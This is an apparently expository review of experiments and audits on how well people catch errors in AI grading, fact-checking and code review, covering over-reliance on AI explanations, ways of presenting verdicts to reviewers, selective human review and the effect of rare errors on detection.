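| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | about 72% | about 63% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Overall verdict only | at least 78% | 53–57% |
| Overall verdict and confidence | at least 78% | about 53% |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | at least 78% | 53–57% |
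| Quotations, reasoning and all verdicts | 86% | about 44% |
| Quotations, reasoning, all verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | about 69% | about 58% |

The last column is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the middle column. (Raters who saw only search results or quotations did not know the AI's verdict, so they could contradict it without realizing.)

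Raters who saw the AI's quotations but not its conclusions were the most accurate overall, judging 73.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were more accurate than the quotations-only group when the AI was right, but much less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which was not significantly different from that of unassisted raters.

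In signal detection terms, the quotations made raters more discerning, while the reasoning and verdicts mostly made them more likely to agree with the AI. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, was roughly 0.9 without help and 1.2 with the quotations. It was 0.9 again with the reasoning and verdicts added, although those raters saw the same kind of evidence.

Jain and colleagues' explanation is that the AI is often wrong about these sentences, so its conclusions mislead people, but its searches are still useful. A quotation can be genuine and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see the quotation without the AI's conclusion have to draw their own.

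The table also allows a rough comparison of the two formats. Raters who saw only the overall verdict had the equivalent of a holistic grade, and those who saw the claims with reasons and verdicts had the equivalent of an itemized one. Raters with the itemized version raised fewer false alarms (14% against perhaps 20%) but also caught fewer errors (about 44% against 53% or more). Jain and colleagues do not report a direct test of this difference. The itemized version also included quotations and reasoning, so the separate verdicts may not have caused the difference.

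The evidence that confidence scores cause over-reliance is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the overall verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted raters (p = .042), while those who saw the verdict alone did not. But the smallest p-value among the forms of help without a significant effect was just above .054, so the two results may hardly differ. When raters already had the reasoning and all the verdicts, adding a confidence score made almost no difference. Surprisingly, seeing a score did not make raters more cautious, even though the AI's confidence in these sentences was never above 62% and the researchers had told raters to read the score as roughly the chance that the AI was right.

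Showing raters two opposing cases did not lead to over-reliance, but it also did not help them when the AI was right. Those raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some of them ignored it.

Raters took longer per sentence with every form of help than with none, and longest when they had only search results. Those given quotations also took longer than some of the other groups, perhaps because they opened the sources more often.

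### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, and the majority vote was then right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Using these votes for the doubtful sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than when unassisted raters judged the doubtful sentences.

Part of that gain may have come from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. A later round gives a fairer comparison, since both groups came from the same practiced pool. Routing then reached practically the same result with unassisted raters (90.3%) as with raters who saw the quotations (90.5%). Individual unassisted raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the quotations no longer helped significantly. Raters who saw everything, including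 the confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unassisted raters.

The harm from showing reviewers everything is better established than the benefit of showing only evidence. Jain and colleagues found the harm in more than one round. The benefit appeared among less practiced raters with a p-value of .023, which is not very strong evidence when nine forms of help were each compared with the unassisted group. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about .006.

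A new teaching assistant reviewing grades may benefit from having the relevant passages pointed out, while a teacher who has marked the same exercise for years may do better without the AI's opinion. However, practice on the task may not fully explain the later round's results, because those raters had also worked on other fact-checking tasks, and the people who stayed may have been better to begin with.

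A bonus for accuracy did not make raters more critical of the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than those without AI help. The bonus seemed to slow raters down by about the same amount whatever they saw, so they probably did try harder, but this didn't help them catch the AI's errors.

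### An explanation or the passages behind it

An earlier experiment found that explanations and evidence affect people differently. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were true. Some workers had no help, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw a short explanation ChatGPT wrote from the same passages. The explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, which was right 78% of the time.

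| What workers saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given here |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Overall accuracy was almost identical, and reading the explanation took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its explanation did worse than chance, and worse than workers who saw only the claim. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

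Workers with explanations would still catch more errors per hour than workers with passages. If 100 claims have 22 wrong verdicts, as ChatGPT's accuracy implies, workers with explanations would catch about 8 of them in 1.7 hours, and workers with passages would catch about 12 in 4.2 hours. Workers with explanations would also overturn fewer correct verdicts, about 10 compared with 16. Both groups would overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones, making ChatGPT's verdicts less accurate overall.

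Si and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance by showing workers either an argument for each side, as Jain and colleagues later did, or the passages along with the explanation. Both methods reduced over-reliance, but neither made workers more accurate than the passages alone did. The second method is more relevant to grading because a teacher usually has both the AI's explanation and the student's work. According to these results, having the work at hand offers some protection against a wrong explanation, but the explanation adds little beyond the work itself.

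The passages were also much harder to use than a student's answer usually is. They came to nearly 1,900 words per claim, which would take about eight minutes to read in full, so people must have skimmed them. In almost a fifth of cases, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed. A teacher checking the coat answer has everything relevant in a few sentences, so they might lose much less time by ignoring the AI's explanation and reading the original.

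Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices* summarizes one experiment on grading itself. Educators who had AI explanations in ordinary language gave better feedback than those who had highlighted words or no AI help. Their grades were not significantly more accurate, but they were more satisfied with the explanations.

### Checking one step at a time

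The reviewers discussed so far chose how much of the AI's reasoning to read. A program can instead take reviewers through it step by step. A 2025 study by He and colleagues examined a workflow that breaks a complex decision into visible steps. Jain and colleagues, who cite the study, say such workflows can reduce blind over-reliance but may lead people to reject correct AI advice.

The second effect is to be expected, because small chances of a wrong objection add up over several checks. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, a reviewer who wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps will reject 19% of correct four-step answers. With a points total, a wrong objection to one criterion changes only the marks for that criterion. The risk of wrongful rejection should therefore be highest when a single failed criterion fails the whole piece of work, as in Jain and colleagues' fact checks and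 some pass-or-fail assessments.

*The X-AIssessment Assistant* (Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, 2026) describes an essay-grading program in which the AI scores each criterion and gives a short reason, and the teacher must accept or edit every score. The researchers showed a prototype to seven teaching assistants but didn't measure how many errors they would catch. Four of the seven worried about the workload because the explanations, though each was short, together took too long to read. All agreed that they would not use an AI tool that took longer than grading by hand.

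Three of the assistants thought the AI would save time on formal criteria such as language and citation style. One said, "You can almost blindly accept it." But according to the program's own quality report, the AI agreed less with human graders on language than on content. The assistants kept their preference even after they learned this. Requiring a click for each criterion makes sure that a teacher has seen it, but whether the teacher then checks the work depends on what the teacher expects to find.

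### Why a reviewer checks or doesn't

Researchers have offered two reasons why people follow wrong AI advice. One is that checking takes effort, and people check when the benefit seems worth it. Jain and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for this view and for the finding that higher pay for good performance reduces over-reliance. The other, associated with Fok and Weld (2023), is that an AI's explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer.

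Suppose one row of the table for the coat answer reads "gives the price after the rise: met". If the row also points to the words "rises by $20 to $100" as evidence, the teacher can confirm the AI's verdict at a glance instead of looking through the answer for the price.

One explanation for why the pointer helps is that it saves time. If finding the passage takes 40 seconds, 5% of verdicts are wrong and the teacher recognizes 60% of those, the teacher spends about 22 minutes for every error caught. If the pointer reduces the check to 8 seconds, that falls to about 4 minutes. But if only 1% of verdicts are wrong, even the 8-second check takes about 22 minutes per error caught. These times are invented, but they show why skipping checks can be a reasonable decision and not simply carelessness.

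On the verifiability account, quotes help reviewers catch errors because the quoted words can contradict the verdict. If the AI had marked this criterion "met" and quoted "rises by $20 to $110", the teacher would see the mistake. A reason such as "the student correctly calculates the new price" is just as quick to read, but it would look the same whether the verdict was right or wrong.

Pointers work less well for a "not met", because the AI can't quote something that it marks as missing. In the coat example, the AI missed the student's explanation of why the two percentages apply to different amounts. If it had quoted the nearest relevant passage, the teacher would have seen the explanation. But an AI that missed the explanation may well quote something else, or nothing, and then the teacher must read the whole answer. Pointers should therefore be better at exposing credit the student did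 not earn than credit the AI wrongly withheld.

Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) ask whether the rubric labels and quoted passages in explanations of grades reflect how the scores came about or only justify them afterward. The distinction hardly matters to someone checking one verdict, because a passage that meets the criterion supports a verdict of "met" however the AI reached it. It matters more to someone who wants to know why the AI made a mistake and which other grades the mistake may have affected.

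The DeepMind experiments suggest that neither account is enough by itself. Raters who saw the quotations together with the AI's reasoning and verdicts caught fewer errors than those who saw only the quotations. Verifiability alone doesn't explain this, since both groups had the same means of checking. The account based on the effort of checking can, because a ready-made verdict makes it tempting to skip the evidence. But on that account, a bonus for accuracy should have reduced over-reliance, and it didn't, although the raters took more time. Perhaps they spent the extra time reading the AI's reasoning and took that for checking. The 80% target may also have seemed out of reach to many of them.

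Together, the two accounts support showing reviewers of an itemized grade the criterion and the relevant passage first, and the AI's verdict only after they have made a judgment. This would keep the part of the help that made DeepMind's less practiced raters more discerning. It would probably save little time, as would Tufano and colleagues' advice that developers review code before reading the AI's comments. Nobody has yet tested this order on grades with known errors.

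Researchers have begun to measure verifiability directly. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 undergraduates each judged eight AI answers to competition-level mathematics problems without a justification and eight others with one. The main purpose was to find out which AI models could stand in for human raters in larger tests. With 152 judgments per format, the human part of the study is too small to estimate detection rates precisely.

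### Scoring with criteria is a different task

Teachers and examiners have long scored work both by criteria and by overall impression, so research on scoring might help predict how well people will review AI grades. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for people and AI models. They used existing human scores, some for essays and some for AI answers to instructions, and measured how similarly people and an AI ranked the same pieces of work. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

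For one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 on overall scores and between 0.36 and 0.50 on five separate criteria. When the researchers gave GPT-4o examples and more context, its agreement on the criteria rose to between 0.47 and 0.55. For Llama 3.1, an open model, agreement was 0.58 on overall scores and between 0.49 and 0.56 on the criteria. Scoring the criteria separately therefore did not reliably increase agreement between people and AI. The comparison is imperfect because the criteria included spelling and grammar, which the instructions for the overall score told raters to ignore.

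Even a clear advantage for scoring by criteria would be weak evidence of how well people find errors in an AI's grades. Someone scoring an essay has to judge each criterion, while a reviewer sees scores already filled in and can approve them without reading the essay. A scorer's main problem is inconsistency, which researchers can measure by comparing several scorers. The same comparison would not reveal an error that every reviewer accepted, because the reviewers would all agree.

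## Records from audited AI grading and deployed code review tools

Researchers who plant errors know which ones a reviewer missed, but their participants usually work on short tasks with little at stake. Records from real courses and companies show how people handle the AI's own errors under a real workload, when wrong decisions have consequences. But usually nobody apart from the reviewer has established the right verdict. When a teacher leaves an AI grade unchanged, the log looks the same whether the grade was right or the teacher overlooked a mistake.

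Some universities have audited an AI's grades and counted the mistakes. These audits show how many errors a reviewer would have to find. In most of the experiments, researchers set that number in advance.

### An audit of 3,851 calculus answers

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, describe an AI grader that ran alongside the teaching assistants in two calculus courses at the University of California, Irvine. It turned each handwritten answer into typed mathematics and scored it against a rubric, mainly using GPT-4.1-mini for both steps. Only the assistants' scores counted toward the course.

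For the audit, 22 graduate, undergraduate and high school students checked the AI's output on 3,851 answers, using the same rubrics as the AI. They judged 79.8% of its evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% (about 411) incorrect. By the condition derived earlier, a reviewer would reduce the number of errors only if their detection rate were more than about eight times their false-alarm rate, or about four times if "acceptable" evaluations also count as errors.

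Some errors came from misread handwriting. Among the others, Yu and colleagues found two main patterns. The AI took marks off valid solutions that used a method the rubric didn't list, and it was too lenient toward explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained incorrect reasoning. The second kind is probably harder for a reviewer to catch, because a wrongly deducted mark points to a step the reviewer can check, while full marks for a solution that looks like the model answer give no reason to check further.

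The system's design may also favor lenient errors. For most questions, the AI graded each answer twice, once with a flexible rubric and once with a fixed one, and kept the higher score. Suppose each grading independently has a 5% chance of being too harsh and a 5% chance of being too lenient. The final score is too harsh only if both gradings are, which happens 0.25% of the time, but it is too lenient if either one is, which happens almost 10% of the time. Real errors will be less independent, and in Yu and colleagues' tests the higher score was also the closest to the assistants' scores. One of their planned triggers for human review, a correct final answer that didn't get full marks, would again find only harsh errors.

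The auditors saw the AI's grades, so anchoring could have affected the audit. Across the ten quizzes that Yu and colleagues compared, about 80% of the AI's scores were within one point of the teaching assistants', and the AI's scores were 0.40 points lower on average. More than 90% of the AI's scores were within one point of the auditors', and the differences centered on zero. The auditors may have agreed more with the AI because its scores influenced them, or because they used its rubric while the assistants used one designed for quick scoring by people. One point is also a generous tolerance, since two of the questions shown in the paper are worth only three and four points.

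The 10.7% therefore depends on how good the auditors were. If they caught a share D of the wrong evaluations and wrongly faulted a share F of the right ones, the share they called incorrect, q, is pD + (1 − p)F, where p is the true share of wrong evaluations. Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (D − F).

If the auditors caught 60% of the errors and wrongly faulted 3% of the correct evaluations, the true error rate would be 13.5%. If they caught 90% but wrongly faulted 10%, it would be below 1%. These auditor rates are hypothetical, but they show that an audit is of little use for judging the AI until somebody has also measured the auditors' accuracy.

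### When the person was wrong

Chen and colleagues compared the AI's verdicts with the correct answers their two graders had agreed on without AI help. The AI's accuracy was 95.7% on short answers, 93.2% on numerical ones, 91.9% on proofs and 88.6% on questions that asked for an explanation.

The published breakdown of the AI's differences from the consensus is consistent with 53 differences among 710 verdicts (71 questions with ten students each), so we can work out the number of each kind.

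| Cause of the difference | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A different interpretation of the answer or the question | 49.1% | 26 |
| A simple oversight by the AI | 22.7% | 12 |
| A valid approach that the questions did not anticipate | 13.2% | 7 |
| The AI rejected an equivalent form of the right answer | 7.5% | 4 |
| The human graders were wrong | 7.5% | 4 |

In one case of differing interpretations, a student defined a periodic signal by x(t) = x(t − T) instead of the more usual x(t) = x(t + T). The AI called this a notational error, and the graders didn't. A reviewer who accepts the AI's verdict is choosing to grade strictly, so it seems harsh to say they missed an error. The two graders' disagreements with each other were also mostly about interpretation (73%), and the rest were plain mistakes (27%).

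Excluding the interpretive cases and the graders' own mistakes, the AI made 23 clear errors, or 3.2% of all verdicts. Including the interpretive cases raises the error rate to 6.9%. For half of a reviewer's flags to be correct, their detection rate would have to be about 30 times their false-alarm rate at the lower error rate, and 13 or 14 times at the higher one.

The recheck that exposed the four human mistakes covered only verdicts where the AI and the graders disagreed. If the AI and the graders had all overlooked the same minus sign, nobody would have rechecked that verdict. Such a recheck can raise the AI's measured accuracy but can't lower it. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the verdicts where everyone agreed.

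A study of a computer graphics exam in Saudi Arabia went further and changed some of the grades. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten papers in a mix of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, graded 20 of the same papers blind before comparing the two sets of grades. Of 440 separate grades, 116 differed by half a mark or more.

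AlGhamdi re-examined those 116 disagreements against the marking scheme, raising eight human grades to match the AI's and overruling seven of the AI's grades. AlGhamdi also confirmed one human grade over a higher one from the AI, and corrected three other human grades, all for one drawing, for reasons unrelated to the AI. The other 97 disagreements stood because neither grade was clearly wrong.

This resembles the arrangement Tufano and colleagues recommend for code, in which the person reviews first and sees the AI's opinion last. AlGhamdi settled 16 disagreements in favor of one side, and eight of those went to the AI. If those eight decisions were right, the AI exposed eight mistakes that a human grader working alone would have left in place. But AlGhamdi knew which grades were the AI's and had no second expert to consult, so he may have been persuaded to accept a wrong grade in some of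 the eight cases.

AlGhamdi calculated the headline results from the revised grades, so the changes affect those results too. On the 20 papers, the AI's totals were on average 0.68 marks out of 20 too high, and the typical difference in either direction was 0.85. On 15 other papers, where AlGhamdi changed nothing, the AI's first set of totals was 1.18 marks too high and the typical difference was 1.45. The two samples may differ for other reasons. Still, 15 of the revisions each brought the AI's and the human's grades at least half a mark closer, which adds up to almost 0.4 marks per paper.

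In five of the seven overruled AI grades, the AI had given credit for the right keywords even though the student had not shown an understanding of the concept. This resembles the leniency toward familiar-looking explanations in Irvine, although the AI model, subject and language were different.

### Seven graders and the same 56 projects

The AI was harsher than the teaching assistants in Irvine and more lenient than the lecturer in Saudi Arabia. Having several AI models grade the same work helps show how much depends on the model. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, did this with 56 projects by statistics students that teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison covered 22 criteria worth a total of 100 points.

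| AI grader | Mean difference in either direction | Mean difference, AI minus assistant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | 14.0 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.3 | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27.7 | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.0 | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |

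All seven were harsher than the assistants on average, by 6 to 48 points. For GPT-6 Sol, the differences in the first two columns are the same size, so it graded nearly every project lower than the assistant had. The stronger models were among the harshest, so choosing a more capable AI does not guarantee less work for the reviewer.

These figures don't show that the AI graders were wrong. The assistants' marks were simply the marks the students received, and they may have been generous. The AI graders also had no report on whether the students' code ran.

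The type of error matters as much as its size. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the assistants did, but its marks were about 41 points lower than theirs. An instructor who trusted the assistants' standard could add 41 points to every mark and remove much of the difference without reading any projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much smaller average difference, but it ranked the projects least like the assistants did and its errors went in both directions, so someone would have to find them one by one. A reviewer who sees one grade at a time can't easily tell a uniform shift from an individual mistake.

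In Alexander's main experiment, the models both wrote and graded projects. On average, a model gave its own final work about 9 points more than the other models did, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself 37 points more, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave itself 7 points less. Models that graded themselves generously tended to grade everybody generously, so favoritism doesn't explain all of the 9 points.

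Alexander also took one AI-written project about earthquakes and made seven copies, each with one planted fault. Each of the seven models graded the original and every faulty copy three times. The original averaged 95%. When the data were random numbers described as real measurements, six models gave the project 0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. None of the other six faults lowered the average by more than 5 points. A false main finding lowered it to 92%, and a broken reference to a table didn't change it.

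When the same model graded the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, so a drop from 95% to 92% is too small to notice in a single grading. A reviewer who receives a holistic grade of 92% cannot tell from the number that the project's main result is false. The models also commented on each criterion, and they may have named the fault there even when the total hardly changed. Alexander's test measured only the totals, so it shows how easily a fault can go unnoticed in an overall score, but not in an itemized grade.

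### Labels made without seeing the verdict

Many studies of AI graders have people label the same criteria as the AI and then count how often the two agree. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* with an AI judge used to train another model in mathematics. The judge decided whether each item on a short list, such as a required step or a known mistake, applied to a solution. Two of the researchers labeled 664 items from 100 solutions, and their labels matched the judge's 89.3% of the time. The paper calls the human labels independent but does not specify what the labelers could see.

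Xie and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects the agreement rate for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeler gives each answer. If two labelers each say "met" at random for two thirds of the items, they will agree on "met" for 4/9 of them and on "not met" for 1/9, or about 56% in all. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 55%, so the judge and the researchers achieved roughly 76% of the possible improvement over chance. That is "substantial" agreement on a common scale, which uses the term for values from 0.61 to 0.80.

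The same agreement rate can give very different kappas. If both sides had said "met" 90% of the time, chance agreement would have been 82%, and agreement on 89.3% of items would have given a kappa of only about 0.41. Kappa is useful for checking AI grades of strong students, because an AI that approves everything would agree with people most of the time but have a kappa of 0.

For grades with more than two levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. On each of two questions in AlGhamdi's exam, the AI and the lecturer gave the same grade 60% of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.15 for one question and 0.65 for the other. An AI's scores can also agree with a lecturer's even when its reasons are wrong. On the drawing question, the weighted kappa was 0.74, yet the AI correctly explained why students had lost marks in only 3 of 11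 cases, compared with 92.8% of cases over the whole exam.

None of these statistics measures how well reviewers catch errors, because a person who labels a criterion without seeing the AI's verdict can neither accept nor reject it. If the blind labels are right, they show how often the AI is wrong (p). They don't show the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, which describe what people do after seeing the AI's answer. People may know the right answer when they work alone but abandon it when the AI disagrees, as some of the tutors who judged praise apparently did.

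Measuring the share of an AI judge's errors that a reviewer catches requires both blind labels and a log of the reviewer's changes. If the 71 disagreements among Xie and colleagues' 664 items were all errors by the judge, one hypothetical reviewer might overturn 60 wrong verdicts and 10 right ones, while another overturned 10 wrong verdicts and 60 right ones. Blind labeling would find 71 errors in both cases, and both logs would show 70 overturned verdicts. Comparing the logs with the labels would show that the first reviewer caught 85% of the errors and the second 14%.

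A university could make this comparison fairly cheaply by having one group of graders label a sample of criteria without seeing the AI's verdicts, and another group review those verdicts in the ordinary way. The first group's labels would be the reference for checking the second group's reviews. If some of the reviewers checked the same grades in holistic form, the university could compare the two formats, provided it had an independent reference for the overall scores.

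### Sending only the uncertain grades to a person

A course with thousands of answers may not have enough staff to review every grade. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had people review only the grades the AI was uncertain about, which cut manual grading time by 40 to 90%. They measured uncertainty by self-consistency, which means they had the AI grade each answer repeatedly and treated it as uncertain if its grades varied.

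Selective review can even produce better grades than full review, as DeepMind's fact checks suggested. In the earlier invented example, checking all 1,000 verdicts reduced the number of errors only from 50 to 48.5. Suppose the same person checks only the 300 least certain verdicts, which include 35 of the errors. The reviewer now fixes 21 errors and makes about 8 correct verdicts wrong, which leaves 37 errors and takes less than a third of the time. Most of the benefit comes from the reviewer checking fewer correct verdicts and so spoiling fewer of them.

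Having people review only the grades on which an AI is inconsistent works only if its errors are concentrated there. Xie and colleagues had their AI judge evaluate ten solutions ten times each. Its judgments were consistent on 98.3% of the items but differed from people's on about 11%. Most of those differences must therefore have been on items it judged consistently, which a person reviewing only the inconsistent items would never have seen. In AlGhamdi's study, two sets of AI grades for the same papers differed from each other by 0.78 marks on average, but the first set differed from the lecturer's by 1.45.

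An overgenerous AI can also look reliable. In Alexander's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same total three times in a row for a third of the final submissions it graded, more often than any other model. Alexander attributes this to its tendency to give the maximum score. A self-consistency check would classify such a grader as certain about the submissions in which it no longer found faults.

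Other rules for choosing what people review can fail by selecting too much. AlGhamdi's system flagged any paper close to a grade boundary, and so flagged 76.7% of them, which left the lecturer reviewing most of the class. Yu and colleagues used a narrower rule for the hardest questions. The AI graded each answer three times, and they flagged an answer if exactly one grading gave full marks. They acknowledge that they have no systematic method for deciding when a person should step in.

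### Code review tools in daily use

Companies use AI in code review on a much larger scale than universities use it in grading, and they record what developers do with its suggestions. The best evidence on review time comes from Meta. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila et al., 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and drafts a code change to address it. In a randomized trial, reviewers who saw these drafted changes took 5.5% longer to review. The slowdown disappeared when Meta hid the changes from reviewers by default.

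A plausible explanation is that the patch mainly helps the author, who has to fix the code, while the reviewer has one more thing to read. Because the trial assigned patches at random, differences between teams or projects are unlikely to explain the result. But the trial measured time, and longer reviews might have caught more bugs. A grading interface could similarly hide the AI's reasons until the teacher asks for them. That would probably save time, but the teacher would lose a chance to notice a reason that contradicts the AI's verdict.

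*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), by Cihan and colleagues, reports that developers at Beko, a maker of household appliances, marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved. This figure measures what developers did with the comments, not how many were correct. A developer may resolve a wrong comment because the suggested change is harmless and arguing would take longer, or leave a correct one open because the problem is minor or belongs to a different task.

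The share of comments that developers resolve is a poor measure of a review tool's accuracy, as two invented cases show. At one company, 70% of the tool's comments are correct, and developers resolve 85% of the correct ones and 48% of the wrong ones. At another, only 40% are correct, and developers resolve correct and wrong comments at the same rate, 74%. Both companies would report that developers resolved about 74% of comments, and neither figure would account for bugs the tool missed.

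The result also depends on which action researchers count, since developers are choosier when they have to change their code than when they only close a comment. A grading log in which a teacher "approved" 95% of the AI's verdicts has the same weakness as Beko's 73.8%, and may be even less informative because approval is usually the default.

Developers in the WirelessCar field experiment also worried about false positives and how far they could trust the AI. Nobody had planted bugs in the code or established which ones it contained, so the experiment can't show which version of the tool helped developers catch more bugs.

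In deployment, the amount of work arriving for review can matter more than how a tool presents it. He and colleagues take up this problem in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026). Suppose a team has 30 hours a week for review and receives 40 code changes, which allows 45 minutes for each. If AI doubles the number of changes, the team has to cut each review to 22.5 minutes, let 40 changes a week pile up, or approve some unread. A 5.5% change in review length is small by comparison.

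AI graders can create the same imbalance. In AlGhamdi's study, ten copies of the AI working in parallel graded 60 papers of 20 questions each in about 45 minutes. At the 20 seconds per verdict assumed earlier, a person would need 6.7 hours to check all 1,200 verdicts.

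## Whether the results hold for rarer errors, other reviewers and stronger models

Errors were more common in the experiments that measured detection than in the audits of AI graders. Every suggested grade in the Greek study was wrong, as were a fifth of the AI verdicts shown to the tutors and two fifths of those on DeepMind's doubtful sentences. In the audits, the AI graders made clear errors on about 3% of verdicts in the engineering exercises and 11% of answers in Irvine. People who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully or be less willing to object, so the experiments may overstate the share of errors that people catch in real review.

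### When there is little to find

Psychologists have studied how well people find rare targets mostly in visual search, such as looking for a tumor in a mammogram or a weapon in a suitcase. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

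*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity did not change measurably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

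In grade checking, the rare target is a wrong verdict, and a reviewer may be right to become more reluctant to overturn verdicts as errors become rarer. To leave as few wrong verdicts as possible, a reviewer should overturn a verdict only if what they see is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for a wrong verdict as for a correct one, where p is again the share of wrong verdicts. The reviewer in the earlier invented example, whose sensitivity (d′) was about 2.1, would then catch 86% of the errors when half of the verdicts are wrong, 38% when 5% are and 14% when 1% are. An experiment with 50% wrong verdicts would therefore overstate the detection rate in a real course with fewer errors, even if every reviewer behaved ideally.

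Teachers may not show the effect as strongly as people in visual search experiments, because much of it depends on feedback and teachers seldom find out whether a verdict they approved was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting borderline cases as members of the rare category, so teachers who see few real errors might even begin to object to trivial ones.

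But expecting few targets can be enough to make people miss them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in advance and got no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A teacher who hears that an AI grader is 90% accurate may likewise expect few errors and miss them.

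A majority vote did not help in that case. If each person has a chance q of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority of three people is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q),

which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. Having three assistants check the same AI grade and following the majority therefore won't catch errors that most of them would miss individually. With less extreme proportions of cancerous cells, voting did reduce errors.

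Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling app. Only 20% of the cells to be labeled were cancerous. The researchers mixed in other pictures that came with feedback, and varied how many of these showed cancerous cells. When 20% of them did, people missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% did, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A course could copy this by planting wrong verdicts in the review queue and telling teachers at once whether they had caught them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. With an accurate AI grader, the extra false alarms could easily spoil more grades than the extra detections correct.

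Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than planted errors.

### Rare errors and AI advice

Kunar tested AI advice with students who searched mammograms for cancers. Each student saw 1,000 images per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The AI marked the right place for 60 of the cancers, marked the wrong place for 20, and left the other 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

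When the marks appeared with the image, students missed 29% of the cancers. When students first gave their own judgment, then saw the marks and could change their answer, they missed 21%, with no significant difference in false alarms. This comparison tests Tufano and colleagues' advice to review first and read the AI's comments afterward, although with mammograms instead of code.

The advantage of showing the AI's marks late came mainly from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. Where it was in the right place, students who saw it late missed more cancers than those who saw it earlier (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first judgment. The better order therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. By a rough calculation from the published averages, showing the marks late would have led to more missed cancers overall if the AI had marked more than about 75 to 85%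 of cancers correctly, assuming the students behaved the same way.

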